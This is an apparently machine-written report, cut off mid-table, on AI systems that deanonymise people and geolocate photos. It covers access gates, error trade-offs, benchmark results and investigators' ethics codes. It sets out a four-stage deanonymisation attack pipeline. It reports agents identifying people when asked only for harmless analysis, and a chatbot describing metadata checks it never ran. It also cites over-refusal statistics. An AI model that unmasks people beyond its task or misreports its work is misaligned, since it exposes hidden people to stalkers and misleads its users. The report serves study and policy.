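# Separating Legitimate from Harmful Uses of AI That Identifies and Locates People

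## What these capabilities are and what a gate has to decide

An inference capability is an AI model's ability to derive a fact about a person (identity, location, job, health) that the input does not state. Models that accept text and photographs now have such capabilities. A model may name the town in a holiday snapshot, or the person who wrote a few months of pseudonymous forum posts. Journalists and human rights groups use these capabilities to document crimes, but stalkers and security services can use the same capabilities to find people who are hiding from them. Developers respond with gates, which are rules or mechanisms that determine whether, and how fully, a model answers a sensitive request.

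Suppose a former soldier has left his country and begun to talk about what his unit did to prisoners. A recent photo of him outside a house circulates online with no caption. Four people upload it to the same model and type the same question, "Where is this?" A war-crimes researcher wants to know whether he really left the country, because a witness still within reach of his old commanders may not be able to speak freely. A freelance reporter wants to check his account before she sells her article. A former partner who used to beat him wants to turn up at his door. An officer in his country's security service wants him to stop talking.

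The model does the same work for all four of them. It uses the roof tiles, the utility poles and the slope of the land behind the house to narrow the location from a continent to a country to a street, and the correct street is the same each time. Training the model to be better or worse at this task would change all four answers together, so it wouldn't separate the researcher from the officer. They differ in who they are, what they want and what they will do next, all of which lie outside the capability.

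A capability like this is dual-use, meaning that the same steps serve legitimate and harmful ends. The same problem arises in biology, where a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise could come from a vaccine developer or from someone modifying a virus (Wybitul, *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, 2025). For photo location, Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) lists investigative journalism among the possible benefits, and covert surveillance, doxxing and discriminatory policing among the risks.

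Security officers, at least, do use AI for surveillance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance among seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic banned the accounts, but according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), the government of Mali ran its surveillance platform locally on other models.

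### From a photo or a post to a person

Geolocation means working out where a photo or video was taken, or where the author of a text was, without using location metadata, the GPS coordinates that a phone can write into an image file. Platforms may strip those coordinates on upload, and *GeoCloak* (2026) points out that the picture itself then becomes the main evidence. *Not Where You Think* (2026) left well-known landmarks out of its test images, and reasoning models could still infer locations. Models can also work from text. In a test that Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes, models placed some Twitter users within a kilometre of home using only dialect, sports teams and transit lines.

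This differs from a model repeating something it memorised in training, which was the main worry of earlier privacy research. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of models inferring personal attributes from text that a user supplies. Deleting every mention of the soldier from the training data would do little to protect him, because the model locates the house from its general knowledge of houses, roads and vegetation.

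Deanonymisation means linking a pseudonymous account or a redacted text to a real person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps, building a profile of the writer from what they wrote and then matching it to a known identity. One example uses interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had released partly redacted to protect the speakers. An AI agent (a model that can run web searches and act on the results) extracted clues from a transcript, looked for a researcher who fitted them, and checked the candidate against the rest of the conversation. The team checked the results manually and judged that the agent had correctly named nine of the scientists.

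The two capabilities overlap in practice. In Anthropic's location test, the task was only to find where each user lived, but the models regularly tried to identify the user first. One user had posted a memorial to a grandmother that included her surname, and two models searched surname or genealogy records for the family. A gate that restricts only identification or only location will have trouble with an agent that uses one as a step towards the other.

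Investigators did all this by hand long before AI could. Open-source investigation, or OSINT, uses publicly available material such as posts, photos, satellite images and registries. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the UN human rights office and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, sets standards for it. The protocol defines open source information as information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. Matching the skyline in a video of an airstrike to a satellite image qualifies, but messaging the person who filmed the video does not, because that is soliciting information from an individual. War-crimes investigators depend on such methods because states refuse them entry, they often receive their mandates long after the events, and they seldom have police powers where the crimes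 took place.

The models mainly reduce the work and money needed to find someone. Practical obscurity is the protection people have when finding them is possible but takes a lot of either. The phrase entered US Supreme Court doctrine in 1989, in a ruling (reproduced by FindLaw) on whether a CBS correspondent could obtain a man's criminal record from the FBI. Many entries in such a record were already public in some courthouse, but the Court saw a "vast difference" between papers that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and a single computerised summary. Lermen and colleagues argue that this protection no longer holds for pseudonymous accounts. Their models used the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, but a run on one profile cost between one and four dollars.

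AI reduces the labour needed to identify or locate someone, which helps some people more than others. A security service already employs analysts, and a war-crimes researcher may have colleagues who can spend a week on one photo. A freelance reporter or a former partner has neither, so the model may let them do searches that were impossible for them before. Anthropic expects well-resourced organisations to gain as well, because they can work through data they hold but have never had the staff to read.

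### What a gate can observe

When the photo arrives, a gate can use at most four kinds of information. The first is the account, which may carry a verified name and employer or only an email address. The second is the stated purpose, if the user gives one. The third is the content of the request, including the picture, the wording, and any name or address that comes with it. The fourth is the pattern of use, such as whether the same account asked about the same man yesterday, or about four hundred faces from a demonstration.

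A gate cannot observe the user's intention or what the user will later publish. It has to guess at both from the four things above, and some of these are easy to fake. All four people in the example can type that they research war crimes. As Wybitul notes, context drawn from the request or the chat history comes from the user, so an adversary can make it up. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes a training method from OpenAI, reports the same weakness in models trained simply to refuse, which handle openly malicious requests but can fail when the user hides the purpose.

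Patterns are harder to fake, though a user can break them up. In a blog summary of the deanonymisation work, Lermen points out that the attack divides into summarising profiles, computing embeddings (numerical representations of text that make similar texts easy to find) and ranking candidates. Each is a routine task for a language model.

The decision in the 1989 case had to rest on even less. The correspondent had asked under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Court held that neither the requester's identity nor the purpose of the request could count, which left only the material itself. If a journalist was entitled to the record, so was a landlord, an employer or anyone with a suspicion to confirm. The justices settled on a categorical rule that a third party's request for law enforcement records about a private citizen is refused when the records reveal nothing about the agency's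 own conduct. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but not with the rule, because it would seem to protect even a candidate for Congress who had been convicted of tax fraud five years earlier.

### Two ways to be wrong

Blackmun's candidate illustrates a false refusal, in which a gate blocks a legitimate request. The opposite error is a harmful answer, in which the gate lets through a request with a harmful aim. Developers have to score the two separately, since a model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer. OpenAI's 2025 system card, the safety document for its since-retired models o3 and o4-mini, reports both scores. On the standard test, o3 stayed within policy at least 98% of the time in every category of disallowed request, but it complied with only 84% of benign requests.

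A refusal doesn't belong in this count if the model declined only because it couldn't tell where the photo was taken. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested models on 52 unpublished photos for the investigative group Bellingcat. One model declined a photo because the image held too little information. Another, GeoSeer-fast, called four photos "not suitable for geolocation", which could mean either that it was unable to locate them or that it was refusing to try.

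If the four requests are identical in everything the gate can observe, a developer can't reduce one error without increasing the other. A gate that answers a share *p* of all such requests blocks a share 1 − *p* of the legitimate ones and answers a share *p* of the harmful ones, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Answering everyone, refusing everyone and tossing a coin are equally uninformed policies that differ only in who bears the mistakes.

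Only information that correlates with the user's aim can bring the sum below 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the legitimate requesters hold a credential from a newsroom or a human rights group, and that one in twenty of the harmful ones can get one. A gate that answers only credential holders has a false refusal rate of 50% and a harmful answer rate of 5%. The sum is now 0.55, which is better than the coin, but the gate still refuses half of the legitimate requesters, quite possibly including the freelancer. Accepting weaker credentials as well would let in more of both groups. Without new information, making the gate stricter or looser mostly trades one error for the other.

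Wybitul argues that if a developer asks for credentials only where the model would otherwise have refused, verification gives legitimate users an option they lacked, and safety need not suffer so long as the checks are hard to pass dishonestly. That seems right for a model that already refuses these requests, but where a model now answers freely, a new check burdens honest users. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call the general problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, meaning that a restriction may cut legitimate use by more than it cuts misuse. They would restrict a capability only when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and a targeted way to intervene exists.

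A gate can also allow a partial answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* proposes this for dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity, where a general reply may be safe but a detailed one dangerous. For the photo, that would mean naming the country but withholding the street. The researcher who only wants to know whether the soldier got out would lose nothing. But an investigator matching a picture to one bombed building needs the exact location, and so does the former partner. Postma and Ramalho built their own scoring system partly because the common one barely distinguishes an error of 500 metres from one of five kilometres, a difference that matters a great deal in their work.

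A further difficulty is who decides which aims are harmful. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes" and admit that the judgement is value-laden and political. The officer's government would call his request law enforcement, and it might be if the photo showed a kidnapper. Their definition also leaves out accidents and incompetence, such as when a well-meaning volunteer asks the model for a name, gets the wrong one and posts it, causing serious harm.

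### Inferring, telling and publishing

The volunteer's mistake involves three separate events: the model infers a fact, its answer discloses the fact to the user, and the user publishes it. A model translating a shop sign may recognise the street but leave out the address because the request doesn't call for it. A user may also learn a fact and never publish it. Most gates act on disclosure because the developer still has control at that point. Training can weaken the model's ability to infer such facts, but this makes the model worse for everybody. Publication happens on somebody else's website, outside the developer's control.

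Doxxing belongs to the last of these events. It means publishing identifying or private information about a person without their consent, in a way that exposes them to harm. Posting the soldier's street address would be an example. *Doxing* (Douglas, 2016) also defines it by public release, although the dictionary entry it cites includes searching for the information as well. Douglas divides releases into those that reveal who someone is, those that expose private details such as a home address, and those that damage someone's credibility. He argues that a release can be justified when it exposes wrongdoing in the public interest, but only if it reveals no more than is needed to do so.

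By this definition, the former partner who learns the address, tells nobody and drives there has doxxed no one, yet giving him the address was enough to cause the harm. In the researcher's case, the harm comes from publication. Suppose the gate correctly answers her and correctly refuses the partner and the officer, but she then prints the street in her report to show that the witness is real. Both men can read it there, so the soldier is no safer than if the gate had answered everyone, even though it decided every request correctly.

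In April 2025, ChatGPT users discovered how well o3 and o4-mini could work out where a photo was taken. OpenAI responded in a statement to TechCrunch, which PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) carried on 18 April. OpenAI said visual reasoning would help with accessibility, research and finding locations in emergencies. It also said that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and added protections against identifying private individuals in images, and that it was monitoring for abuse.

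The Vox writer Kelsey Piper gave o3 a family holiday photo of a beach, with sand, waves and a cloudy sky, and it correctly guessed the place. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* reports her objection that a stalker could get everything he needed this way without the model ever sharing "private or sensitive information". OpenAI's system card supports her point, because its tests in this area cover only naming a person from a picture and making "ungrounded" inferences, which are guesses the input does not justify, such as what job a stranger does. Neither covers a stalker who already knows his victim's name and asks the model to identify a beach from the shape of its waves, because the answer names nobody and the photo justifies it.

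## What current models can infer about people, and how often they are wrong

Kelsey Piper's beach example was a single photo, which isn't enough to tell a reliable skill from a lucky guess. That takes many cases with known answers, scored on precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's identifications that are right, and recall is the share of identifiable people it finds. An operator can trade one for the other. A system that gives a name only when the evidence is overwhelming will wrongly name fewer strangers, but it will also identify fewer people correctly.

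### Linking accounts to people

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues measured both recall and precision. In their first set of tests, they gave a web-searching agent summaries of people's posts. The team started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, links and handles from the profiles. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, for 67% recall and 90% precision. It nearly always gave no name for the rest.

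The redacted interviews with scientists were harder. The agent correctly named nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research and named two wrongly, for a precision of 82% by the team's own judgement. Results on Reddit varied with what people posted about. The agent found 13 of 25 academics at 72% precision, but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, probably because generic talk about software jobs reveals little about who someone is. All these runs together cost less than $2,000.

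An agent that uses a commercial search engine makes a poor experiment, since nobody can tell how much of the work the search engine did. The team therefore built a second attack that matches profiles between two fixed collections, in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model condenses each user's posts into a short list of facts, such as a job, a city and a few hobbies.
2. **Search.** Software turns each list into an embedding and retrieves the candidates whose embeddings lie closest to the target's.
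3. **Reason.** A model compares the target with this shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate, or nobody.
4. **Calibrate.** Each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the operator throws away everything below a chosen threshold.

Models were already good at the first stage. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier system, AutoProfiler, whose developers reported 85–92% accuracy at extracting personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts. The larger gain came from the third stage, reasoning. The team tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 Hacker News accounts and measured the share of matches each method found at 99% precision. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. Extraction and search alone found 4.4%, and adding reasoning raised this to 45.1%.

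At 90% precision, increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 reduced recall only from 68% to 55%. Posting less protected people much more. In a test on Reddit film forums, the attack could link 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both of the places compared, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

All these recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Researchers must know the right answers to score a test, so they used Hacker News users who link to their LinkedIn pages and were therefore not hiding. The Reddit tests split one person's history into two artificial accounts, which will resemble each other more than a main account and a secret one. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for real targets, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess more rashly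 on an ordinary profile.

A newer test avoids part of the problem. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used 822 fictional interviews that a model wrote from public facts about real people, all of whom had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. The researchers removed direct identifiers and blocked search results from that forum. The five best of the 15 model configurations named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. Standard redaction software, which masks names of people, places and organisations, helped little. In a sample of interviews where at least one model had already identified the person, at least one still did so 85% of the time after masking, because a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone without a name.

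Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 real interviews in the set that Lermen and colleagues had sampled, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The gap between this rate and the 47% in the artificial test suggests how much such tests can overstate an attack's success. But the gap is itself exaggerated, because the search of the real interviews used a smaller model and counted only matches that the researchers could verify. The true rate for such interviews is unknown, but probably lies between the two figures.

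Models may identify people even when nobody asks them to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave agents an anonymised dataset and a second source with overlapping clues. When asked only for a harmless analysis, Claude 4.5 still identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. When asked to identify the person, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20. The same team gave an agent 40 search histories from the logs that AOL released in 2006, choosing histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. The agent linked ten of them to named people, and the researchers corroborated each match with public records. Such a match connects a person's name to their searches about an illness, a debt or a divorce, so it can reveal information about their health without the model inferring anything medical.

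### When most targets have no match

In the matching tests above, every target had a true match in the pool, which is seldom the case in real searches. If a security service compares anonymous accounts with its files on known dissidents, most of the accounts will belong to people it has no file on, and any name the search returns for those accounts will be wrong.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let π be the share of targets who have any match in the pool. Three rates describe the attack:

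- **TPR**, the true-positive rate, is the share of matchable targets that the attack names correctly. It is the same as recall.
- **FMR**, the false match rate, is the share of matchable targets for whom it gives the wrong name.
- **FPIR**, the false positive identification rate, is the share of unmatchable targets for whom it gives any name.

Precision is the number of correct names divided by the number of all names:

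precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attack correctly names half of the targets who have a match, and gives a wrong name for 2% of targets with a match and 2% of those without one. If half of the targets have a match, precision is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 93%. If the security service runs the same attack on 10,000 accounts, of which only 100 belong to people in its files, it gets 50 correct names. It also gets 2 wrong names from those 100 accounts and 198 from the other 9,900. Only 50 of the 250 names are right, so precision falls to 20% even though the attack's rates of correct and wrong names within each group are unchanged.

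This favours the former partner over an agency searching among thousands of strangers. He already knows whom he is looking for and may know that she posts on a certain forum, which would put his π close to 1. The agency's π is much lower, so it will make many more mistakes. It may accept them if its officers are willing to question 250 people to find 50.

An operator who wants fewer false matches can raise the confidence threshold. This lowers both FPIR and TPR, so the system also finds fewer of the people who do have a match. Lermen and colleagues report that their attack still found at least 9% of matchable users at 90% precision when only one target in 10,000 had a match. They conclude that the few people who can be identified remain at risk even in a very large pool.

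The general point seems right, but the 90% is less certain than it looks. The test included 5,000 targets without a match. One wrong guess among them would make FPIR 0.0002, and with π at 0.0001 that would push precision below a third, even if the attack found everybody it could. The result must therefore come from a threshold at which the attack made no wrong guesses on those 5,000 targets. That is impressive, but it can't rule out a true FPIR of up to about 0.0006 (at 95% confidence), at which fewer than 2% of the names would be right. A stricter threshold does still find some people, but a test of this size can't show how far an operator could trust the names when matches are that rare.

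### Locating photos and writers

The largest recent test on photographs is Anthropic's, from September 2026. Its researchers took 6,000 geotagged Flickr pictures from every continent, hid the tags, and asked models where each picture was taken, without web search or any other tool. They had no human results for the same photos, so they used published scores from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene, as a proxy.

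| Who guessed | Median error | Share within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr, Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | not given |
| GeoGuessr, Master Division | 174 km | not given |
| GeoGuessr, Gold Division | 1,714 km | not given |

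Anthropic concluded from this that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities" at locating outdoor photos. The comparison with GeoGuessr players is loose because each side had an advantage. Players can turn and move around in the scene, which the models could not do with a still photo. But Street View shows only what a camera sees from a road, while a Flickr photo may contain a pub sign or a famous skyline.

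*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on the same scenes, using 42 rounds from the game's world championship finals. The better of the two finalists in each round scored the equivalent of a 70 km error, while the best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the equivalent of 207 km. This does not contradict Anthropic's table, in which only the Mythos models beat the champions, because Mao and colleagues did not test those models. The finalists and models also worked under different conditions. The finalists had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had 40 steps and had to state coordinates from memory. Opus 4.8 did better when it could not move, with an error equivalent to about 110 km.

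Low averages in such tests can also hide good guesses. Across all the models, 46% of the championship attempts scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or abstained. Some of the models that abstained most were accurate when they did answer, although they may have skipped the hard scenes.

With a median error of 37 km, a researcher can tell that a soldier has left his country but can't find his address. Finding an address depends more on the share of near-exact answers, which is much lower. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, the five models that were best at naming places got the country right 82–89% of the time and the street right 27–45% of the time, though the benchmark had only 11 street questions.

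*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 photos taken in California of the kind a stalker would have, including selfies and views of private homes. The study counted a guess as precise if it fell within 564 metres, the limit in California's privacy law. GPT-5's guesses were precise for 17.4% of the photos and Gemini 2.5 Pro's for 19.7%, compared with 6.0% for 268 untrained people who could search the internet. Photos taken around a home were harder to locate than photos taken in public places, and photos in which the clue was a reflection were the hardest. Newer models would probably do better than these 2025 ones.

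The models of 2025 already did about three times as well as an untrained person, but were still wrong about the exact place four times out of five. I would not take much comfort from that error rate, because a former partner often knows which city his victim moved to. A model that can choose between neighbourhoods then gives him the information he lacks, even if it could not have identified the city itself.

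Text, at least in small amounts, reveals less about where someone lives. Anthropic used a public collection of geotagged tweets from 2010 and asked models to find the homes of 1,697 users from one week of posts, with a restricted search tool. The median error ranged from 20 km for Mythos Preview to 31 km for Sonnet 5. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 km. The researchers also gave the models pseudonyms without any posts, to check that they had not memorised the collection, and no model beat the New York guess.

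At least one model placed 135 of these users, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Most of the 135 had mentioned a dormitory, a venue or a street. Anthropic attributes another 23 to luck. The models located the remaining 17, about 1% of all these users, from dialect and similar hints. Models can therefore locate people from such hints, but they rarely succeed with a week of posts. Anthropic expects that they would do better with unrestricted search and permission to identify the users first.

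### What investigators found

Investigators have run smaller tests on the tasks they do themselves. In June 2025 Bellingcat asked 20 models to identify where 25 of its staff's own travel photos were taken, and used Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, as the control. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens and all the other models did worse.

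Bellingcat repeated the trial two months later with 24 models, leaving out five photos it had since published. The results, republished in GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, showed that newer models did not always do better. Google's AI Mode came first, but GPT-5 did considerably worse than the earlier winner, o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had just withdrawn. One photo showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Only AI Mode named the right town. Most older models got the country right but chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, while two versions of GPT-5 put the beach in France. Most of the models invented something at some point in the trial.

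Those models are long out of date. In October 2026, Postma and Ramalho returned to the question for Bellingcat to check Anthropic's "superhuman" claim. They found that models had improved greatly but concluded that humans remain key.

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* describes a different test, run in 2025 by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The center showed seven chatbots ten published news photos and asked whether each photo was real, who took it, and where and when. Of 280 queries, 14 produced the correct place, date and photographer. The best model, GPT-5, got all three right just over a quarter of the time.

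That result is far worse than the geolocation scores, partly because the task depends on finding the original picture. A reverse image search does this by matching pixels, but the chatbots mostly wrote a description of the photo and searched for those words. Many photos fit a description like "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen". One model matched that phrase to a shelled flat in Ukraine, when the photo showed earthquake damage in Morocco. Grok misidentified flooded streets in Valencia as Venice, Italy, based on a man's "Venice Beach" shirt.

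Every chatbot also called at least one of the real photos AI-generated. GPT-5 did so with a Reuters photo of destruction in Gaza, on the grounds that it couldn't find the image in any news outlet. This may be the worst of these mistakes for someone documenting a war, because it could lead them to discard good evidence.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control, so access controls on a commercial service don't restrict it. How much those controls can achieve therefore depends partly on how good open-weight models are.

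In 2025, open-weight models were well behind closed ones at locating photos. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed et al., 2025) tested 25 models on photos that resembled social media posts, most of which contained some text. The best closed model, GPT-4.1, placed 61% within a kilometre of the true location, and the best open-weight model, Qwen-2.5-72B, placed 36%. All the models did poorly on ordinary street scenes from around the world, where even GPT-4.1 came within 100 km only 11.6% of the time.

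A year later, the answer depends on the task. On photos, Kimi K3's median error in Anthropic's test was ten times that of Mythos Preview. The gap was smaller in the share of photos placed within a kilometre, which is what matters to a victim. Kimi K3 placed 16.7% that closely, compared with 23.7% for Mythos Preview and 9.9% for Sonnet 5, a closed model with the same median error as Kimi K3. On the tweets, Kimi K3's median error was 26 km, lower than Sonnet 5's.

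Open-weight models may now be as good as proprietary ones at putting names to texts. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among Wen and Li's five best configurations. With web search switched off, the three strongest open-weight models still named 15–28% of the interviewees from what they had learned in training, so cutting off search would not fully stop them from identifying people. However, Wen and Li did not test Anthropic's models, and their interviewees all had some presence on the web. Open-weight models might still be worse than proprietary ones at identifying someone who has taken care to leave few traces.

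For its third test, Anthropic had a model write simulated social media posts for two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata, then asked models to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. Kimi K3 did about as well as the best models on the easy and medium cases but fell behind on the hard ones, where the posts contained more noise and the characters were more careful. Anthropic calls these results only suggestive because the simulated posts were repetitive and unnatural.

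### Cheap answers and confident mistakes

The median case in that simulation held about 37,000 words of posts. Anthropic estimates that a human analyst would need two and a half hours to read the posts and much longer to analyse them. Mythos Preview finished in about 11 minutes. Wen and Li's five best configurations averaged between 41 seconds and a little over four minutes per interview, and the slower ones were no more accurate. Ko and colleagues found that an agent with plain instructions could match, and sometimes beat, the Netflix attack, which had once required a purpose-built algorithm. Given only two noisy film ratings per person and 1,000 candidates, GPT-5 identified 79.2% of the users, compared with 56.0–60.2% for the old method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5.

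Apart from the best photo results, the main change is that inferring things about people is cheaper and faster, and the user no longer needs an investigator's skill. Unfortunately, investigators also needed that skill to notice when an answer was wrong.

A model's stated confidence gives some indication of whether it has named the right person. When Wen and Li kept only the names that a model had marked as high or very high confidence, precision for the six strongest configurations rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. But the labels mean different things in different models. Names that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked "very high" were right 97% of the time, and those it marked "high" were right 44% of the time. When a model answered incorrectly even though the right name had appeared in the search results, it named another specific person in 82% of cases.

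Models' explanations are even less reliable than their labels. Researchers at Georgia Tech (2026) asked models and champion GeoGuessr players to locate the same images and give their reasons. The best model was right 90% of the time and the players 96%, but the models' reasons were often vague or made up, even when the answer was correct. James Hays, who co-led the project, believes that the models recognise a place for many reasons at once and then search for evidence to support the answer. If he is right, reading the explanation is a poor way to check the answer.

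In the Tow Center's test, Copilot's answer described reading a photo's metadata, running the photo through three image search engines and consulting US copyright records, but the file had no metadata. The answer credited the picture to a John Smith and placed it at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow, but it showed the aftermath of an earthquake in Myanmar. A professional would compare the picture with others of the cathedral and reject the answer within a minute. A volunteer who asks for the name behind an account has no such easy check. People named the wrong strangers online long before AI could help them, but they had to do the work themselves, and the wrong name did not come with a detailed account of how it had been verified.

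## How professional investigators decide whom to identify and what to publish

Professional investigators treat a name or location as a lead until they have checked it, and then decide whether anyone else should learn it. Since 2020, several groups have written codes for both steps. These codes are probably the best available description of legitimate use, so developers who want their safeguards to allow accountability work need to know what the codes require and how much of that a model could check.

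### What the codes require

The Berkeley Protocol, by OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, is the most detailed professional guide. Much of it concerns keeping online material usable in court, but it also limits what investigators may gather. Under its principle of data minimisation, they should collect only information that is necessary for, and proportionate to, a purpose they can state. Before saving a post, they should assess whether it is relevant, seems reliable, is likely to disappear and is safe to download, and what duties they take on by holding it. If they monitor an account over time, they should record why.

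The protocol treats geolocation as an ordinary technique, but calls for "special caution" when investigators try to recognise a specific person from their features, because this usually takes forensic training and lay attempts can be wrong or prejudicial. It also says that analytical products should include personal data only if the people concerned have consented and the data serves a direct investigative purpose. Read literally, the consent requirement would let a suspected war criminal prevent investigators from naming him in these products, which is almost certainly unintended.

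A group that publishes its findings relies on the public interest, rather than consent, to justify investigating someone. Bellingcat's *Editorial Standards & Practices* bars researchers from going beyond what they reasonably need to obtain evidence of suspected wrongdoing, and from publishing private details without "fully justifiable public interest reasons". Researchers should try to give the people they accuse a chance to reply, avoid needlessly exposing a subject's relatives, and take care with people who merely appear in someone else's photo.

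Bellingcat's *Principles for Data Collection* adds questions for staff to answer before they use any information:

- Does it serve both the investigation and the public interest?
- Could publishing it harm anyone, especially if it turns out to be wrong or out of date?
- Is there another approach that would do more good or less harm?
- Can researchers verify it, and correct it later if they have to?

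Bellingcat's rules also allow staff to use generative AI to help with a geolocation, but staff must tell their editors early on, a human employee must verify every result, and Bellingcat must tell readers that it used AI. An earlier version of its *Editorial Standards & Practices* has no section on AI.

The *Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* (2023), known as the ObSINT guidelines, come from a working group of practitioners in a European Union project. They recommend that investigators write a public interest statement at the start, explaining the work's purpose, and revisit it throughout. Investigators should gather as little personal data as they can and replace names with codes as early as feasible. Before publication, the text should undergo a privacy review and be cut to what the public interest requires.

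Rules like these can conflict. *Setting Your Moral Compass*, Hanham's workbook for the Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, sets out five steps for handling such conflicts: identify the dilemma, get the facts, weigh the options, test the decision on colleagues, then act and learn from the result. Analysts weigh the options using several ethical approaches, such as asking which option does the most good or which best respects everyone's rights.

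Hanham acknowledges that these approaches can conflict. In one exercise, two students spot what may be preparations for a North Korean missile launch while an American president is threatening war. Publishing would treat everyone equally but could escalate the crisis. The exercise is based on the experience of a real analyst, who did not publish. Somebody else did shortly afterwards, and the analyst later said they would still choose not to.

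In *Ethical Considerations for Open-Source Investigations into International Crimes*, Koenig (2024), who helped coordinate the Berkeley Protocol, says investigators should first check what the law allows, then what their profession's code says. If the code doesn't address the question, they should weigh safety, accuracy and dignity. The safety of bystanders, relatives and even perpetrators counts. Dignity means treating people as more than a means to an end, which may involve asking for consent before using something sensitive that they posted.

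The answer to her second question depends on who is investigating. Journalists are often not allowed to misrepresent who they are, whereas human rights researchers may use fake accounts to protect themselves. If someone asks a model to help set up such an account, the request can't be judged proper or improper without information about who is asking.

### How investigators check a finding

In 2017 Bellingcat used social media videos and satellite images to locate the site of an execution. The reporter Gisela Pérez de Acha discusses the case in PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists*. The case is a useful example because the finding was striking but still needed some checking.

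An investigator with a video like this should save it first, since graphic material is among the most likely to disappear from platforms. For use in court, the Berkeley Protocol calls for at least the web address, the page's source code and a capture of the full page. It is also good practice to record a hash, a string of characters computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. The investigator then works on a copy and leaves the original untouched.

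Next, investigators try to establish where the video came from. They look for the earliest copy online, though this may not be the original, because people may have shared the file in private chats first. They also check whether the person who posted it is connected to a party in the conflict, and whether that person's other posts suggest that they are really in the country.

To answer such questions, investigators build a profile of the poster, which is also how an attacker starts to unmask a pseudonymous account. But investigators can usually stop before identifying the poster because, according to the protocol, knowing who made an item is helpful but generally not critical for authenticating it. A model could therefore help check whether an account really posts from Kharkiv without identifying its owner.

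Investigators find the place by looking in satellite images for the same arrangement of fixed features, such as buildings and roads. Shadows can reveal the time of day. Satellite images taken at different times may narrow down the date if something in the scene changed between them. Bellingcat noted what appeared to be bloodstains in the satellite image of the execution site, exactly where the people had died.

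Those stains are good evidence that Bellingcat had the right place, because another site would be unlikely to have dark marks in the same positions. They are weaker evidence of blood. Pérez de Acha argues that journalists should treat such a finding as a lead and look for a witness or someone who analysed the stains directly.

Corroboration helps only if it is independent. The protocol lists circular reporting, in which several accounts trace back to a single source, as one problem with online material. A second AI model may not be independent either, since models can make the same mistake, as several did with the Noordwijk photo.

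Investigators should then state how sure they are. The ObSINT guidelines suggest rating each finding separately, using a fixed set of confidence levels. For the execution site, investigators might report high confidence in the location but less in the nature of the stains, a difference that a single rating for the whole investigation would hide.

Finally, somebody should try to prove the finding wrong. Koenig recommends that investigators look for holes in their own investigation and that colleagues review the work. In this case, a colleague could search for another site with the same layout, or for a satellite image from before the execution that already shows the marks. Such an image would show that the marks are not bloodstains from the execution, but it would not disprove the location.

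### The tests the codes share

Seven tests recur in the codes, though the wording varies. Bellingcat's two documents cover all seven, while the others leave some implicit. The table gives a judgement of whether a model could apply each test from a single request, only from a longer exchange with the user, or not at all.

| Test | What the investigator asks | Could a model judge it? |
|---|---|---|
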